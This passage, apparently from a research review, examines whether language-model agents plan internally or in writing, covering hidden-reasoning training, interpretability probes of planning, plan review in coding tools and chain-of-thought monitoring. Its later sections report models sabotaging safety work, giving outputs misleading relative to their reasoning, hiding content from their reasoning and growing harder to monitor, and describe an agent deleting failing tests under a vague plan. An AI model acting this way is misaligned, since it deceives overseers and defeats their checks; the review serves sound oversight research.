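The maze result is weak evidence, because the test had only about 200 mazes and a gain of three points is about six of them. The Sudoku gains are much larger than chance would explain, and computation alone doesn't account for them. An ordinary 32-layer network solved 80.0% of the small Sudokus, while the two-layer network solved 89% with 15 repeated passes, using about the same amount of computation. When Noci and colleagues kept the repeated passes but trained only the last vector to make a prediction, the model improved less. Both the extra passes and the training to predict future tokens seem to help.

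The method worked much less well when added to models that had already been trained. On the GSM8K word problems, a 1B model went from 38.0% to 39.0% with four hidden steps and to 37.9% with six. A 0.5B model gained at most 0.7 points on the same test and nothing on Sudoku. Noci and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may already teach these models to look ahead, which would leave less to gain. This is doubtful for the 0.5B model, which was very poor at Sudoku both before and after. Someone finetuning an agent would want the method to improve planning in an existing language model, and so far it has done little of that.

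### Written plans compressed into codes

Another approach begins with written plans and shortens them. Chen and Niu (2026), in *iCLP*, had DeepSeek-V3 summarise each step of many correct solutions as a short plan, usually one sentence. They trained an encoder to turn each plan into six codes from a codebook of 2,048, and a decoder to reconstruct the plan from the codes. They then added the codes to the vocabulary of Qwen2.5 models as special tokens and finetuned the models on solutions in which six codes came before each written step.

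The finetuned model writes six codes, then a step of reasoning in ordinary language, then six more codes, and so on. These are the 7B model's scores:

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | CodeContests | HumanEval, after training on CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 85.4% | 15.8% | 53.0% |
| Finetuning with plans in words | 57.4% | 87.3% | 19.4% | 56.5% |
| Finetuning with plans in codes (iCLP) | 74.3% | 90.1% | 26.7% | 66.5% |
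| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 83.7% | 91.7% | 19.2% | 53.2% |

The codes did much better than the same kind of plan in words. Chen and Niu argue that plans in words are tied to particular questions and their details are easy to get wrong, while a code captures what many plans have in common. This is plausible, since a model can learn to choose among a few thousand reusable codes more easily than it can learn the exact wording of thousands of sentences. But reinforcement learning without plans scored well above the codes on MATH, so the codes are not the best way to improve at mathematics.

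Chen and Niu also report that the method uses 10% fewer tokens on average than ordinary chain of thought, but the results vary by benchmark. The 7B model used 7% fewer tokens on TheoremQA but 22% more on MATH. The codes still save text compared with methods that write plans in words.

It is debatable how much hidden planning iCLP involves. Each set of codes describes only the next step, so it wouldn't count as an explicit plan even if it were written in words. All the reasoning stays in the text, where later steps can use it. The codes are also visible tokens, though a reader needs the decoder to understand them. They are best thought of as shorthand for short instructions, and they don't show that a model can plan many steps ahead in a single pass.

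### Guidance as a vector

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PILOT*, remove the plan from the text completely. They leave the main model unchanged and train a small adapter about 0.5% of the model's size. The adapter reads the model's internal activity for a question and produces one vector, which it inserts at a late layer, just after the question. The model then writes its reasoning and answer as usual.

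The researchers trained the adapter using hints that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote, one for each problem. For mathematics, they kept only problems that the main model failed alone but solved with the hint, and discarded any hint that let the model answer without seeing the question. This left 543 problems for the 7B model. They then averaged the model's internal activity over the words of each hint. The adapter first learned to produce something close to that average from the question alone, and then to produce vectors that led to correct solutions. After training, the model runs without the hints or DeepSeek.

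The study compares this with two ways of putting the hint into words. In one, DeepSeek writes a hint for each test question and the researchers add it to the prompt. In the other, they finetune the model to write its own hint before it solves the problem. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | MATH500 | AIMO | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 71.0% | 43.4% | 88.3% | 71.3% | 57.6% |
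| DeepSeek's hint in the prompt | 72.6% | 43.4% | 89.3% | 73.3% | 54.0% |
| Finetuned to write its own hint | 72.2% | 42.2% | 88.0% | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| PILOT's vector | 75.2% | 45.1% | 89.2% | 77.4% | 61.6% |

The vector did best on four of the five tests and nearly tied with DeepSeek's hint on GSM8K. Some of the leads are small. The 1.7-point lead on AIMO amounts to one or two of its 83 problems. The results on the two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, are stronger.

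Zheng and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from a bottleneck in the text. A small model has to interpret the hint and follow it in the same text where it solves the problem, and misreading the hint can lead to mistakes. With a vector, the model doesn't have to interpret a written hint. This hypothesis fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

### Are written plans hard for small models to use?

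This is evidently not a general weakness of small models, because they can follow written guidance in other settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans greatly helped a 30B coding agent that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. EAGLET's plans did the same for an untrained 8B agent, and a skill file did so for a 4B agent.

The difference most likely comes from what the text contained. The instructions for PILOT's hints allowed only one core strategy in one or two sentences, with no numbers, code or steps. A hint to use a certain data structure adds little for a 7B model that already knows the standard methods. Sonnet wrote its plans after exploring the code, so it could name the faulty file and describe what was wrong with it. PILOT's adapter receives only the question, so if the question were a bug report, the adapter's vector couldn't contain what someone would learn by reading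 the code.

The comparison also favours PILOT because its adapter was trained on correct solutions, while the model that received DeepSeek's hints was not finetuned. Ordinary finetuning on the same filtered problems, with no hints in the text, scored 75.7% on HumanEval, within two points of PILOT and well above the model that learned to write hints. On MBPP, ordinary finetuning scored only 56.4%, so training on good examples does not fully explain PILOT's advantage there.

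It is also unclear how much of the vector is a plan. When Zheng and colleagues used the same fixed vector for every question, a 1.5B model still got about half of PILOT's gain on MATH500. A fixed vector can't contain a plan for a particular problem, but it might make the model more careful or push it towards a useful style of working. With the 7B model on HumanEval, the fixed vector gave only about a fifth of the gain, so the part that depends on the question matters too. But replacing DeepSeek's hints with hints from the 7B model itself lowered its MATH500 score by only 1.6 points and slightly raised its HumanEval score. So the benefit doesn't depend much on a better planner's knowledge, whereas with coding agents the source of the plan made a large difference.

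A fairer test of the bottleneck would give one model the same guidance as a vector and as text. The researchers already extract a vector from each hint for training. After training the model equally with both forms, they could insert the vector for some test questions and put the hint's text in the prompt for others. They could then repeat the comparison with long, specific plans. If small models struggle to read plans, the vector's advantage should grow as the plans get longer. If the content matters more, the written plans should work better, because averaging a long plan into one vector should lose the file names and the order of the steps.

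## Can a plan that was never written be found inside the model?

Researchers have to examine a model's internal activity to find out whether it has a plan it didn't write down. They usually start by training a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from that activity. They record the activity while the model writes, then test whether the probe can predict something the model will write later.

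### Why a readable future isn't a plan

A probe can pass this test even when the model has no plan. For example, the model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 only needs to add two to the last number, so it would write the same sequence even if nothing inside it represented 10 until it had written 8. A probe can also detect information that the rest of the network never uses.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. A model plans for a word or idea only if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

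1. *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to produce that word or idea later, and not just as the next token.
2. *Backward planning:* the same representation causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for it.

The second condition excludes answers that are merely available early. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the early representation doesn't affect the words leading up to "Austin".

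This definition requires strong evidence but very little foresight. Planning just one word ahead is enough, and the model doesn't have to compare possible futures the way a chess program does.

### How "accountant" produces "an"

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to study how a model chooses between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Each layer of the model contains a block of units that transforms the information at each position in the text. These units are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate the block, but it has far more units and uses only a few of them at a time. Each of its units, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as accounting. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. They can also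 trace which features activate which others, and change a feature to see what effect this has.

In Qwen3-14B, a prompt about someone who handles financial records activates features for accounting and for the word "accountant". These features then activate others that promote "an".

Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All of them chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but only the 14B model did as well with "an". The two smallest always chose "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between. The smaller models seem to make such mistakes even when they can work out the answer. In a similar task, the model is given a text in which there were five dogs and four of them left, and has to continue from "Now there". Models below 14B could calculate that one dog remained, but still produced phrases like "are 1 dog".

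Changing the planning features showed that they affect the choice between "a" and "an". When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they had the beginnings of the same mechanism. Far fewer planning features were active when these models failed than when they succeeded. The changes had almost no effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default and a model needs the planned word only to override it.

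Two simpler explanations are possible. The "accountant" features might directly make "an" more likely. But when the researchers froze all the other features and repeated the test, the effect was much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate features. Or the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the larger models used a similar mechanism. The evidence for latent planning here is good, but only for about the smallest plan a model could have.

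### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet requires planning further ahead. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known example, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the Plan?*, the model was given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, before writing the second, the model already had an internal representation of "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. Both the rhyme and the words before it changed, which meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But the study had only a few such examples, and other researchers can't repeat it because the model is closed.

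Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen3, using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the couplets properly, but with little planning. It typically began the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound.

They then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, and had the model complete each one while they still steered it towards the new rhyme. If the altered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from that line,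 but it reached it equally often from both.

A small minority of couplets were exceptions and showed planning over a phrase. In some, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word.

Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion with simpler methods. They averaged a model's activity over 85 lines that end in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. This method, called steering, needs no transcoder, so they could test 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed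 in a golden light".

They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. Every model produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had made that rhyme more likely. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in 1B models.

The second part of that test is weaker evidence of preparation than it seems. A steering vector averaged over lines that end in words like "light" and "night" may carry some of their meaning as well as their sound. The model could then write about a bright or dark scene, where "light" would be a natural last word even if the model hadn't prepared a rhyme. The preparation may also start late. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples, and they usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Hanna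 and Ameisen found something similar with "in the night".

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Maar and colleagues' steering worked in every model when they applied it to the last word of the first line. But this may only change the word that the model looks back at when it produces the rhyme, so the result doesn't show that the model had planned the rhyme in advance.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities by comparing the rhyme word with the line break after it. A model that has formed a plan by the line break should be able to use what it stored there. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break, about eight tokens ahead, and did so better in larger models. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than one based only on word frequency.

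They then replaced the activity at one position with activity from a run whose first line called for a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they did this in every layer at once.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
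| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. Five attention heads accounted for most of the effect in that model. The other models kept attending to the rhyme word, even when a probe could decode the rhyme from the line break.

These results come from only five pairs of prompts, though the gap in the table is far too large to be luck, and they don't rule out plans stored elsewhere. They are still the clearest evidence that a successful probe can find information that plays no part in the model's output. Even in Gemma-3-27B, they establish only forward planning, because Ma and Rui measured the rhyme but not whether the words before it had prepared for it. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B, and that it worked in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma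 and Rui didn't test.

### Planning in short programs

Code is closer to what agents write. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python problems that its instruction-tuned version could solve. They looked for internal features that promote a word the model hasn't written yet. They counted a feature as planning only if suppressing it changed the next token, changed something between that token and the later word, and removed the later word altogether.

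In one problem, the program has to sort pairs by their second item. The model does this with an instruction containing the number 1, Python's index for the second item. Features for "1" were already active when the model was about to write the comma that introduces this instruction, eight tokens before it would write the "1". When those features were suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

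By this standard, the model planned in 13 of the 60 problems and improvised in 11. The other 36 were inconclusive. In some, the later word was already in the prompt, so the model might just have been attending to it. In others, suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense, which could mean that the suppression removed a plan or damaged the model.

Before instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. A split this uneven would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, although the planned problems may have been harder. On one planned problem that it failed, writing a formula for a number series, the model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning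 refines existing planning instead of creating it. This is some of the only direct evidence on how further training affects latent planning, and it suggests that training can help a model choose between plans it could already form. Maar and colleagues' measures of planning were also generally higher in instruction-tuned models.

### Upcoming paragraphs

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked further ahead in the text but set a lower standard for planning. They count a model as planning if someone can decode information about upcoming text from its activity, whether or not the model uses that information. This definition includes the model that counts in twos.

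Researchers recorded Llama-3.2-3B's activity at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from it. One method copied the activity into a fresh run with no other text and let the model continue. Another trained a simple map from the activity to a numerical summary, which a separate system turned back into text. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the reconstructions averaged 0.43 and 0.55. Text generated with no information about the paragraph scored 0.20, and text generated from its first five tokens scored 0.50. The activity therefore contained roughly as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens.

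Outlines of whole documents were harder to recover. The decoded outline matched the document's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but even minimal details matched in only 24%. The prompts also listed the document's title and topics, so the activity just after the prompt could reveal the subject even if the model had no plan for the document.

Paragraph plans also seem to form late. In Gemma 2 9B, text decoded just before the paragraph break hardly resembled the next topic (0.12 on a similar scale), but at the break the similarity rose to 0.48. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the model as relatively short-sighted because it mainly represents the paragraph it is about to write.

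### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between models. When Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot, it completed the rhyme with "a crunchy habit" but, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed no sign of having chosen "habit" in advance. The task also matters, since the same small model did plan in some of the Python problems. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan case by case, where planning most improves their predictions, rather than acquiring one general planning mechanism. This would favor planning for the choice between "a" and "an", which comes up constantly in ordinary text, over planning for couplets, which are rare.

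The rest is largely a matter of definition. Maar and colleagues look for any representation of a rhyming sound that affects the line, whereas Nainani and colleagues require features for one particular word. A model that represents only "something ending in -ight" could pass the first test and fail the second. For an agent, the looser kind of plan may well be more useful, because an agent can plan to test a patch before choosing the exact command.

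None of these studies covers a model near the current frontier. The largest open model among them has 70 billion parameters. Planning mostly became stronger with scale, so today's best models may plan much further ahead than the models described here.

### Models finetuned on plans

Emami and colleagues finetuned Gemma-2-9B on plans for Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, and for a simple delivery task. The finetuned models solved nearly all new problems similar in size to those in training. The researchers then stopped each model partway through a plan, listed every possible next action, and trained probes to predict from the model's activations which actions the rules allowed.

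The probes distinguished allowed from disallowed actions almost perfectly from the middle layers onwards. The models had seen only allowed actions during finetuning, so they hadn't learned this distinction from labelled mistakes. Probes for the state of the world detected whether the robot arm was empty, but were poor at identifying which block was on which. The main experiments probed only finetuned models, so they don't show how much the original Gemma already represented.

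The models' outputs often failed to reflect what the probes could read. Emami and colleagues checked whether a model gave every allowed action a higher probability than every forbidden one. They also tested models trained on problems with three to five blocks on larger ones. These are the Blocksworld results for three kinds of training plan:

| Training plans | Allowed actions all ranked first | Goal reached, 6 blocks | 8 blocks | 10 blocks |
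|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random allowed actions | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, without revisiting a state | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

The model trained on optimal plans nearly always chose a good action but gave negligible probability to the other allowed ones. The model trained on random actions ranked actions best on familiar problems but never reached the goal on larger ones. Its training plans had at most five steps, so plan length may explain some of this failure. In all three cases, the probes still worked well on the larger problems, showing that the models' activity distinguished allowed actions from forbidden ones even when their planning had largely failed.

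Emami and colleagues didn't change this activity to see whether the plans changed too, and they say it is unclear whether the models use it when they plan. Even if they do, a model could know which moves the rules allow without having chosen any later ones. To demonstrate latent planning, the researchers would have to find a representation of a later action, such as putting the red block on top, and show that it affects earlier moves.

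Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that reinforcement learning encourages more planning than imitation does. When a model learns by predicting existing text, training supplies the correct "an" even if the model wrongly predicts "a", so poor preparation doesn't affect the text it continues from. A model that learns from its own attempts has to continue from its mistakes, which puts more pressure on it to prepare. They didn't test this hypothesis, but it applies directly to agents, which now often receive both kinds of training.

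### Looking inside agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that moves through a grid to a goal. The agent used the open model GPT-OSS-20B without special finetuning and could see the whole grid. A decoder used the model's activity just before it began its written reasoning to predict the agent's moves. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time and all five of the next moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing among four directions would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time.

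Random guessing is too low a baseline here, because an agent crossing a grid often moves in the same direction several times in a row. If the decoder had an independent 41.5% chance of being right at each step, it would get all five moves right about 1% of the time. The decoder's actual rate was higher. This could be because the model's activity stores a route, but it could also be because the agent walks straight towards a goal whose rough direction can be decoded from that activity.

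After the agent wrote out its reasoning, the decoder predicted the next move better (66.5%) but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. Perhaps the model's internal activity no longer needed to encode the route because the written reasoning already contained it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar shift in a grid with a key and a door. A probe identified the agent's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

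Arghal and colleagues also ran a causal test, replacing the agent's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions where their probes had worked, didn't affect the agent's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced it in all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the action. So the experiment doesn't show that the agent used the multi-step information the decoder had extracted.

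Even a written plan may leave only a short-lived trace in an agent's internal activity. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) measured the trace of an exchange containing a plan in 80 ALFWorld tasks, and the measure fell about fourfold between the first and second actions after the plan. The plan may still matter after that, because its text stays in the context and the agent can look back at it, as most of the rhyming models did with the rhyme word. If a plan exists only in the internal activity, the agent has no such text to look back at.

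The longest-range predictions reported for a coding agent come from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). The researchers collected 22,714 runs of two open models under mini-swe-agent and trained probes to predict whether the program passed its tests, either now or a given number of steps later. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random passing case above a random failing one, so 0.5 is guessing. For one of the models on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was about 0.77 for the current program, 0.55 for the program 25 steps later and 0.52 after 50. On SWE-bench Pro, the figures were 0.82, 0.65 and 0.60. The researchers call the distance over which the probes can predict the "latent programming horizon" and estimate it at roughly 25 steps.

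These predictions can be right even if the model has no plan. Half of the runs contained at most two edits, and the program stays the same between edits, so a probe that detects whether the code is correct now will often be right about the code 25 steps later. A probe could also detect that a task is easy. Srinivasan and colleagues found that predictors of an agent's success relied mostly on how easy the task was, which would explain why the probes still did slightly better than guessing 50 steps ahead. The agents also reason in writing as they work, so some of what the probes detected may already have been in the text.

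Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show that the agent uses the information they detect. The probes also predict only a single fact, such as whether the tests will pass, not the steps the agent will take. An agent could encode such a prediction without having a plan, just as a student may have a good idea of whether an essay will go well before outlining it.

### From a rhyme to a hundred actions

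The best causal evidence covers plans that reach about eight tokens ahead. In Silva and colleagues' data, the median run had 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens. At that rate, a plan covering a hundred actions would span about 70,000 tokens. Most of those steps also add new text from outside the model, such as file contents and error messages. An unwritten plan could guide the agent throughout only if it stayed available in the activations the network stores for earlier tokens. Otherwise the agent has to work out each step from the record of what it has done, which doesn't require a plan for later steps.

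It is also harder to say what to look for, because an agent can write a failing test in many ways, while "rabbit" is one word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing a model's general behaviour, such as making a particular suggestion, back to its causes instead of starting from a single token. They expect this to be possible but note that few researchers have tried it.

Their two conditions still give a usable test. Suppose the agent fixing the date bug is reading files and hasn't yet written a test. Researchers could look for activity that represents writing one, suppress that activity, and let the agent continue. If the agent then never writes the test, the activity meets the first condition. If the agent also stops preparing for the test, for example by no longer checking how the repository runs existing tests, the activity meets the second. If nothing changes, the agent probably has no plan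 at this stage, only a convention that the context triggers later.

No published study appears to have run such a test on an agent finetuned on plans. Thangarajah and colleagues' finetuned models would be a good starting point because their weights are public. Open transcoders for models of that size are scarce, but researchers can steer or replace activity without them. They could measure how a written plan changes the original model's activity just after it reads the plan, then check whether the finetuned copy shows the same change with no plan in its context. If it did, and if removing the change also removed the benefit of finetuning, that would be the first direct evidence that finetuning had trained the network to do some of what the written plan did.

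## Does a written plan give overseers more to rely on than an internalised one?

Researchers can't yet read an agent's unwritten plan for a long task from its internal activity, so an overseer has to work from what the agent writes and does. Suppose the agent fixing the date bug proposes to make the parser accept both day-first and month-first dates, then update any existing tests that fail. A reviewer who knows that other teams depend on the current behaviour can reject this plan before the agent changes any files. She can also edit it, for example by telling the agent to leave the existing tests alone. When the agent finishes, she can compare the plan with the changes. If the plan named two files and the agent edited five, she can start by asking about the files the plan didn't name.

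If the agent writes no plan, the overseer has nothing to review until it acts. If she then finds, for example, a looser parser and altered tests, she has to work out whether the agent changed the parsing rule on purpose.

### Plan review in practice

Some coding tools build this review into a "plan mode", in which the agent explores the code and writes a plan but is not supposed to change anything until the user approves. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (Ronacher, 2025) describes one such mode, in which the plan is an ordinary text file in a special folder. When the mode starts, the scaffold adds instructions to the agent's context. They forbid all edits except to the plan file and suggest four phases: understand the request, design a solution, check it against the user's intentions, and write the final plan. The agent then calls a tool to signal that the plan is ready, and the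 user sees it and decides whether to approve it.

Plan mode, at least in December 2025, was mostly a short prompt with an approval screen at the end. The editing tools stayed available, although Ronacher had expected the scaffold to make them read-only, and the agent seemed to use one of them to write the plan. He found no enforcement apart from recurring reminders that the agent was in read-only mode.

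Relying on the agent to obey instructions is probably enough for a user who just wants a better plan. But it is a weak guarantee that nothing will happen before approval, and an overseer may be reviewing the plan precisely because she doesn't fully trust the agent. Removing the editing tools, or running the agent on a disposable copy of the code, would be a stronger guarantee. Ronacher also doesn't describe anything that holds the agent to the plan after approval.

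Other systems give the reviewer more to do. In *SPOQ* (2026), which coordinates several coding agents, a person validates the plan for each large piece of work and can approve it, request revisions, or override the system's automatic assessment with a written justification. The agents can also stop and ask for help when a requirement is ambiguous. At the software company Atlassian, the HULA system let engineers refine the agent's plan and later review its code. Approving a sensible plan does not guarantee good code, however. According to *AppLooper*'s (2026) summary of the HULA trial, engineers thought the system could save effort on some straightforward tasks but still had concerns about code quality.

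None of these accounts measures how often reviewers catch a bad plan. A high approval rate wouldn't show this, because it could mean that the plans were good or that reviewers skimmed them. A better test would be to plant known faults in some of the plans and compare how many reviewers find by reading the plans with how many they find from the finished code alone.

Many developers limit the risk by keeping tasks small. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) who worked on large companies' production software usually delegated only well-bounded tasks that an agent could finish quickly; for one developer, that meant within about a minute. Checking the result of such a short task may take no longer than checking a plan. Plan review should be more useful on long tasks, but those need longer plans, which Oota and colleagues found agents less likely to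 follow.

### How a written plan can mislead

An agent can depart from its written plan, as Oota and colleagues' coding agents usually did. An overseer can detect this by comparing the plan with the trajectory, but many departures are sensible. For example, an agent should abandon its plan if a test shows that its diagnosis was wrong. An overseer who treated every departure as a warning would get many false alarms.

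It is harder to notice when a plan omits the real reason for an action. Suppose the plan includes "remove outdated tests". A reviewer would read the same words whether the tests were really outdated or the agent had found that they fail with the patch it has in mind. Removing the tests follows the plan in both cases, so comparing the plan with the agent's actions doesn't reveal the real reason. A stated reason can also be false without any attempt to deceive. For example, the models that Liu, He and colleagues trained cited instructions from a skill file that was no longer in their context.

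Some plans are too vague to check. "Investigate the date handling, fix the problem and test the fix" fits almost anything the agent might do to the parser. SWE-agent's four-phase plan has the same weakness, since an agent could complete all four phases and still break other teams' software. Claude Code is instructed to write a plan that is quick to scan but detailed enough to carry out, with the paths of the main files to change. Those paths are probably the easiest part to check. Training agents to comply with their own plans could make those plans vaguer, because a vague plan is the easiest kind to comply with.

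An overseer can test whether a written plan controls the agent by changing the plan. If she deletes the step about tests and the agent then leaves the tests alone, the plan probably controls that part of its behaviour. Devstral-small failed such a test when it reproduced bugs first despite a plan that put patching first. Paglieri and colleagues' Crafter agent, however, learned to follow a person's plans closely. An overseer would have to find an internalised plan before she could change it. But even when editing a written plan changes the agent's behaviour, it doesn't show why the agent proposed the original step.

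### Does written reasoning show what drives the agent?

Many agents also write a chain of thought before they present a plan or act. The chain of thought may reveal more than the plan, because the agent uses it to work out what to do, whereas it writes the plan for a reader. When the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Claude models would continue sabotaging safety work, Claude Mythos Preview did so at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. It was also significantly more likely to produce outputs that were misleading relative to its own reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to behave this way. A plan submitted for approval is also an output, so a reviewer who sees only the plan could miss something that the reasoning would reveal.

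Overseers often use a second model, called a monitor, to read an agent's record and flag misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, scores how well this works by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of misbehaving runs flagged) × (share of innocent runs not flagged)

A monitor that flags every run scores 0, because it clears none of the innocent ones. One that flags runs by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that catches 90% of the misbehaviour and clears 95% of the innocent runs scores about 0.86. The researchers found that monitoring the chain of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor, and frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

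*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, shows that a monitor can catch far more misbehaviour when it reads the agent's reasoning. Astra monitored 263 cases and had to answer without reasoning first. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1.5% of innocent cases, it caught 54% of the misbehaviour from the agent's actions alone and 99% when it could also read the agent's reasoning. The older GPT-5.5 caught 56% and 99%. By OpenAI's formula, Astra's results are about 0.53 and 0.98. A monitor allowed to reason might catch more from actions alone, which would narrow the gap.

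These results show that the reasoning often contained incriminating information, which is all a monitor needs. They don't show that the reasoning was complete, or that the agent would have acted differently if it had written something else. To establish that, researchers would have to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the action changed, much as an overseer can with a plan. The results will also continue to hold only if agents keep writing incriminating information down. According to *Astra's system card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

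### How much models do without writing

AISI tests frontier models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how these models have less and less need to write down any reasoning, and gives Astra's 40-minute mathematics problems as one example.

The independent test of Astra covered a wider range of tasks and gave a similar but much less certain figure. It put Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The existing benchmarks were too easy to measure this directly, and using them alone gave a best estimate of two and a half hours, with an uncertainty range that had no upper limit. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. The assumption is reasonable,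 but the result depends heavily on it.

Some of the individual scores are more informative about planning. Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 solved 63% of the same problems. This suggests that the newest models can carry out more dependent steps before writing anything than the five to seven GPT-5.4 reached, although that result was on star graphs, a different task. Astra solved only 31% of the Sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, another kind of number grid, so it probably still needs to write out steps for many problems.

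OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reasoned better without writing when their base model, the version before any finetuning, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's architecture also improved reasoning without writing. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

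Ordinary progress in pretraining could therefore produce an agent that plans internally, even if its developer never trains it to drop its written plans. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity is associated with better unwritten reasoning, and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models. draganover also cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs its activations through the same layers several times. If so, the argument that long serial reasoning has to pass through written tokens applies less well to Astra, because the loop gives later layers another way to pass information back to earlier ones.

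Models' control over what they write is a separate concern. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that frontier models were surprisingly bad at this, and that control declined quickly with more post-training and more time to reason. The November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control. These findings are hard to reconcile because reinforcement learning is part of post-training, but the effect may depend on what the training rewards. AISI's results agree with the later study. According to 凤凰网科技, newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

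OpenAI acknowledges that both of its measures are imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning in practice, and a 40-minute mathematics problem is very different from a software repair in which every test result can change the plan. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, points out that models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor, in which case overseers would find it harder to confirm that agents were misbehaving less often.

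### Keeping the reasoning in writing

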